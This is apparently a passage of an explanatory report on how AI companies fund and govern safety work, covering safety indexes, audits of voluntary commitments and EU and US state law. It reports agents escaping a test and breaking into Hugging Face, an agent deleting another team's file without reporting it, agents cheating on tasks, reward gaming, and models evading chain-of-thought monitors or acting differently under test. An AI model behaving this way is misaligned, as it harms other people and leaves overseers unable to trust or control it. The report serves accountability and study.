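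Amodei uses competition for staff to spread responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says this almost always works once a few have done so. Safety teams at rival companies can then argue that adopting these practices would help recruit AI researchers, who are expensive and hard to replace. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care. Amodei also admits to a tension in this approach, because being ahead gives a company more influence on the others but speeds up the whole field.

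Employees have organized across companies when persuasion inside one company wasn't enough. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without fear of punishment. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures on July 28, 2026, the day it appeared. A copy of that day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 267 anonymous signers, about 24 percent of the total, compared with 46 percent for the 2024 letter.

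The larger letter was probably safer to sign because company leaders signed it too. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

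Executives could easily support the letter because its signers demanded nothing from them, such as compute, staff or a veto over launches. The signers instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, which is Kaplan's argument for dropping the commitment to pause. Supporters think the letter addresses the real problem, since competition limits what any one company will do, but a skeptic might say it gives companies a reason to wait.

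The OpenAI employee known as roon wondered whether the pauses that summer were a success for the letter, and hoped that companies would act before an incident next time. The letter can't explain all of the pauses, because OpenAI had shut down its training service eight days before it appeared. But the letter may have made later steps easier, because an executive who has publicly supported slowing down has trouble telling the safety team that slowing down is impossible. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

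### Who the safety team reports to

The executive a safety team's leaders report to usually decides on the team's requests. In 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he would stop directly overseeing safety and security so that he could raise money and build data centers. The safety team now reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the security team to Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays reporting by The Information.

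There is a good case for putting safety under the head of research, because Chen can give the team chips and engineers and can change how OpenAI trains its models, which a separate safety department couldn't do. But he is also responsible for making those models more capable, so when the two goals conflict, he has to settle a dispute in which he has a stake. OpenAI had a similar arrangement for deciding Superalignment's requests, and the vice president of research told the team about the refusals.

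Splitting safety from security may also cause trouble, because escaping agents are a problem for both. OpenAI does expect its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity after a serious alert that they can't quickly dismiss, which gives staff some authority regardless of whom they report to. But if the teams disagree, the dispute may have to go to Chen and Brockman, and then to Altman.

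Frequent changes of leadership have probably also weakened OpenAI's safety staff. Aleksander Mądry, who had led its Preparedness team, lost that role in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the team in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI disbanded it in August 2026. The leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risks of new models, serve one-year terms, which OpenAI says balances continuity with fresh perspectives. One year gives a leader little time to build the influence Sutskever had, although a group that doesn't depend on one person is also less likely to collapse when its leader leaves.

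A safety team would have more protection if its head could appeal directly to the board of directors, because executives would then have to explain a refusal to people who could replace them. This protection would still have limits. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board, but he lost his influence over the safety team's budget after the board's attempt to remove Altman failed.

### Which gains have lasted

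The safety gains that have lasted longest are mostly technical. OpenAI has tried to avoid training its models' private reasoning since 2024, through several changes in safety leadership. It extended its monitoring in August 2026, and by November the monitoring covered most uses of its most capable models. Unlike a compute budget, which disappears if nobody renews it, a monitor keeps running until someone switches it off, and that person may have to explain why.

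Safety techniques can become less effective even while companies keep using them. Pachocki says OpenAI is less and less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because its models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. If that continues, keeping the current monitors won't be enough, and the safety staff will have to ask for more compute and people just to maintain the same level of oversight.

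Release gates have a mixed record. In 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, and the promise was still in force about 17 months later, when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic committed to pause even if its competitors did not, but withdrew that commitment after about two and a half years. Progress was very fast at the time, and a pause was becoming more likely and more expensive.

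It is too early to judge Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work. The company plans to start pre-training its next model in January, and the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams that lent the staff will want them back. If most of them are still working on safety when the model is ready for release, the transfers will have been much more than a reaction to the summer's problems.

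## Outside audits of company promises and legal duties to fund safety

AI companies can break safety promises more easily when no outsider checks for compliance. Several groups now grade the companies on their safety practices, and lawmakers have turned some of those practices into legal duties. The graders have found large differences between companies, but they can't see how much each one spends on safety, and few of the new rules mention safety budgets.

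### The AI Safety Index

Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3 from company documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

The indicators fall into six domains. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. These are the overall results and the grades in three of the domains:

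| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
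| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause.

None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on safety. The survey did ask how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their sizes.

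The index gives more detail on which safeguards companies use, with indicators for watermarks, monitoring of internal use, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being assessed. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The method exists, but it takes volunteers and weeks of work.

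Some survey answers are direct evidence of unfinished work. The survey asked companies how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. These answers are hard to compare because a company with a modest framework can finish sooner, and a candid company may rate itself lower.

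OpenAI also said it hadn't tested whether extra training on dangerous tasks would make GPT-5.5 more dangerous. Instead, it tested versions of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, which it considers enough when outsiders can't download the weights. Companies rarely publish their reasons for leaving out a test, as OpenAI did here.

### What graders can't see

OpenAI scored highest in the risk assessment domain in July, the month its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had told the Future of Life Institute that a monitor covered all its standard internal use of coding agents. The institute's survey didn't ask about monitoring during tests, so the reviewers had little chance of learning that the monitor didn't cover OpenAI's hacking tests.

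OpenAI reported that outside testers finished their work only after its staff were already using the model widely. The index recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it begins. But the agents escaped from a test, so following that advice might not have prevented the breach.

Relying on published material also means that a company that protects its models well but says nothing about it will get a poor grade. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it left out spending on protecting model weights because companies seldom disclose it. DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the survey, and neither did xAI, which had answered for earlier editions. Their low grades are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor safety practice.

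Companies can fairly object that the index partly measures agreement with the institute. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another gives credit for answering the institute's survey. But these are two of ten indicators in a single domain, so they can't explain why Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral. The reviewers' general outlook may matter more. An industry panel might have given many more Bs, though it would probably have ranked the companies in a similar order.

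### Promises to the White House

Auditing narrower promises requires less judgment. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models, protect model weights and do safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports.

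Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The wording of the promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how.

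The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, depending on whether Palantir got no marks or full marks. Either figure probably understates what companies do, since describing their defenses in detail could help thieves. They have less excuse for the 34 percent average on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it. The best average, 92 percent for watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-made sound and images, is inflated because companies that don't make sound or images passed automatically.

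The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. For one question, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had such a team and gave it adequate resources, authority, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, both because of the authority they gave their teams. They had made safety reviews part of their launch process and let the teams block malicious users. Inflection scored only 37 percent overall, while OpenAI and Anthropic failed this question despite their high totals, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether a company's safety team has any power.

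Twelve companies got the point for advancing AI safety research. The question was yes-or-no, so a company with five safety researchers would get the same credit as one with 500, and the result doesn't show that the twelve invest enough.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. Its evidence is now two years old. The Safety Index has newer evidence on four of the same companies, but it uses different questions, so it doesn't replicate the study.

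### How often AI agents cheat

Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on what the company has published. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this.

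OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. Even if that came to only 125 runs per model, Astra would have cheated in 1 run and Gemini in about 78, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Astra and Sol could easily be due to chance.

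This spread suggests that many developers could do better, because at least one company has already made an agent that rarely cheats in these scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the task. Developers can change their checks, but competitors may not know how OpenAI made an agent that rarely cheats, so its method isn't necessarily a known safety improvement for them.

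Money probably doesn't explain the differences between the companies. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, yet one of its models cheated more than twice as often as another. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, although their reports are dated only six days apart. The gaps could come from differences in training, model size, or the priority each team gave to the problem. Google's models also did best on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks. If a small safety budget explained Google's poor results on cheating, its models would probably have done badly on this test too.

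Good scores on such tests are limited evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might cheat less when it suspects a test. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, but one of Nvidia's models did worst on hidden instructions, so the partnership doesn't seem to have led to a good result for Nvidia.

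### The EU's duty to provide resources

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. It presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

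Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate resources, which the code lists as staff, money, access to information and compute. They also agree that their management bodies will oversee this. The code also calls for giving the teams that test models enough compute and engineering support to run long tests and repeat them.

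The code doesn't set an amount, so a company can argue that a small team is appropriate. But a regulator can ask who decided on the team's budget and why. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't do that when executives refused its requests for compute. The code might not have helped that team, though, because the team studied how to control future systems and the code covers the risks of models that a company offers in the EU.

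Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and use other adequate means to show the European Commission that it does.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies that break the EU AI Act up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. But the Act itself doesn't list staff, money or compute for safety among companies' duties. To fine a company for underfunding safety, the Commission would probably need to show that the small budget had led to poor testing or weak safeguards.

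Outsiders may not be able to tell whether signatories comply, because the code requires companies to give their safety frameworks to the Commission but not to publish them in full. The Safety Index reviewers found no published framework from Mistral, but the company could have met the code's requirement and still received an F.

### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum for safety staff, money or compute. Both concentrate on disclosure.

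California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the company's internal governance ensures that staff carry it out, which is the closest the law comes to requiring companies to fund safety. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

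The law makes the promises in a company's own framework enforceable. If OpenAI had put its pledge of a fifth of its compute in such a framework, California's attorney general could have sued over it. But this gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and a company can amend its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed that June would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, which has no such ban. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

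Independent auditors with access to internal records could learn more than companies must disclose under either state's rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. The institute's reviewers warned that companies could treat these audits as a formality.

### A fixed share or a required result

In a May 2024 article in *Science*, 25 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Three of the seven Safety Index reviewers, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger and Stuart Russell, were among the 25.

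Spending a third on safety would be a huge change. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third without adding chips, all other research would lose about 29 percent of its compute. This comparison is rough because the proposal covers whole budgets and Anthropic's figure covers only compute. The proposal also doesn't base the one-third figure on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

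A fixed share would grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's pledge, and would bind competitors equally. It would also pay for exploratory research that helps everyone, which companies have little reason to fund on their own.

The most obvious weakness of a quota is that a company could meet it by relabeling more of its existing work as safety. A quota also discourages efficiency. Anthropic's researchers reduced risk at lower cost by making their classifiers far cheaper to run. Under a quota that counted running costs, the company would have had to spend the savings on something else that qualified.

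A duty defined by results avoids both problems. A regulator could, for instance, require that agents cheat in less than 2 percent of runs on a secret test, and let each company decide how much to spend. This works for failures common enough to measure, but poorly for catastrophes, because even 10,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 with much confidence. Companies would also concentrate on whatever the test measured. Google's models did best on hidden instructions and worst on cheating, so a law that used only one of these tests would have missed either their strength or their weakness.

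Company size also complicates the choice. By Epoch AI's estimates, a third of research compute would have been about $47 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about $1.4 billion for Anthropic over the whole year. If both companies released models that could help someone build a weapon, they would need many of the same safeguards, and $47 million might not be enough. A required result would hold both models to the same standard, but a small company might not be able to afford to meet it. Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as California does for its main duties, spares small companies that cost, but it also exempts any that release a dangerous model.

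Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring specific results where good tests exist and disclosure of safety spending everywhere else. Disclosure would need a common definition of safety work and an auditor to check the figures. Companies could still spend too little, but investors, customers and their own safety staff could see how much they spent.
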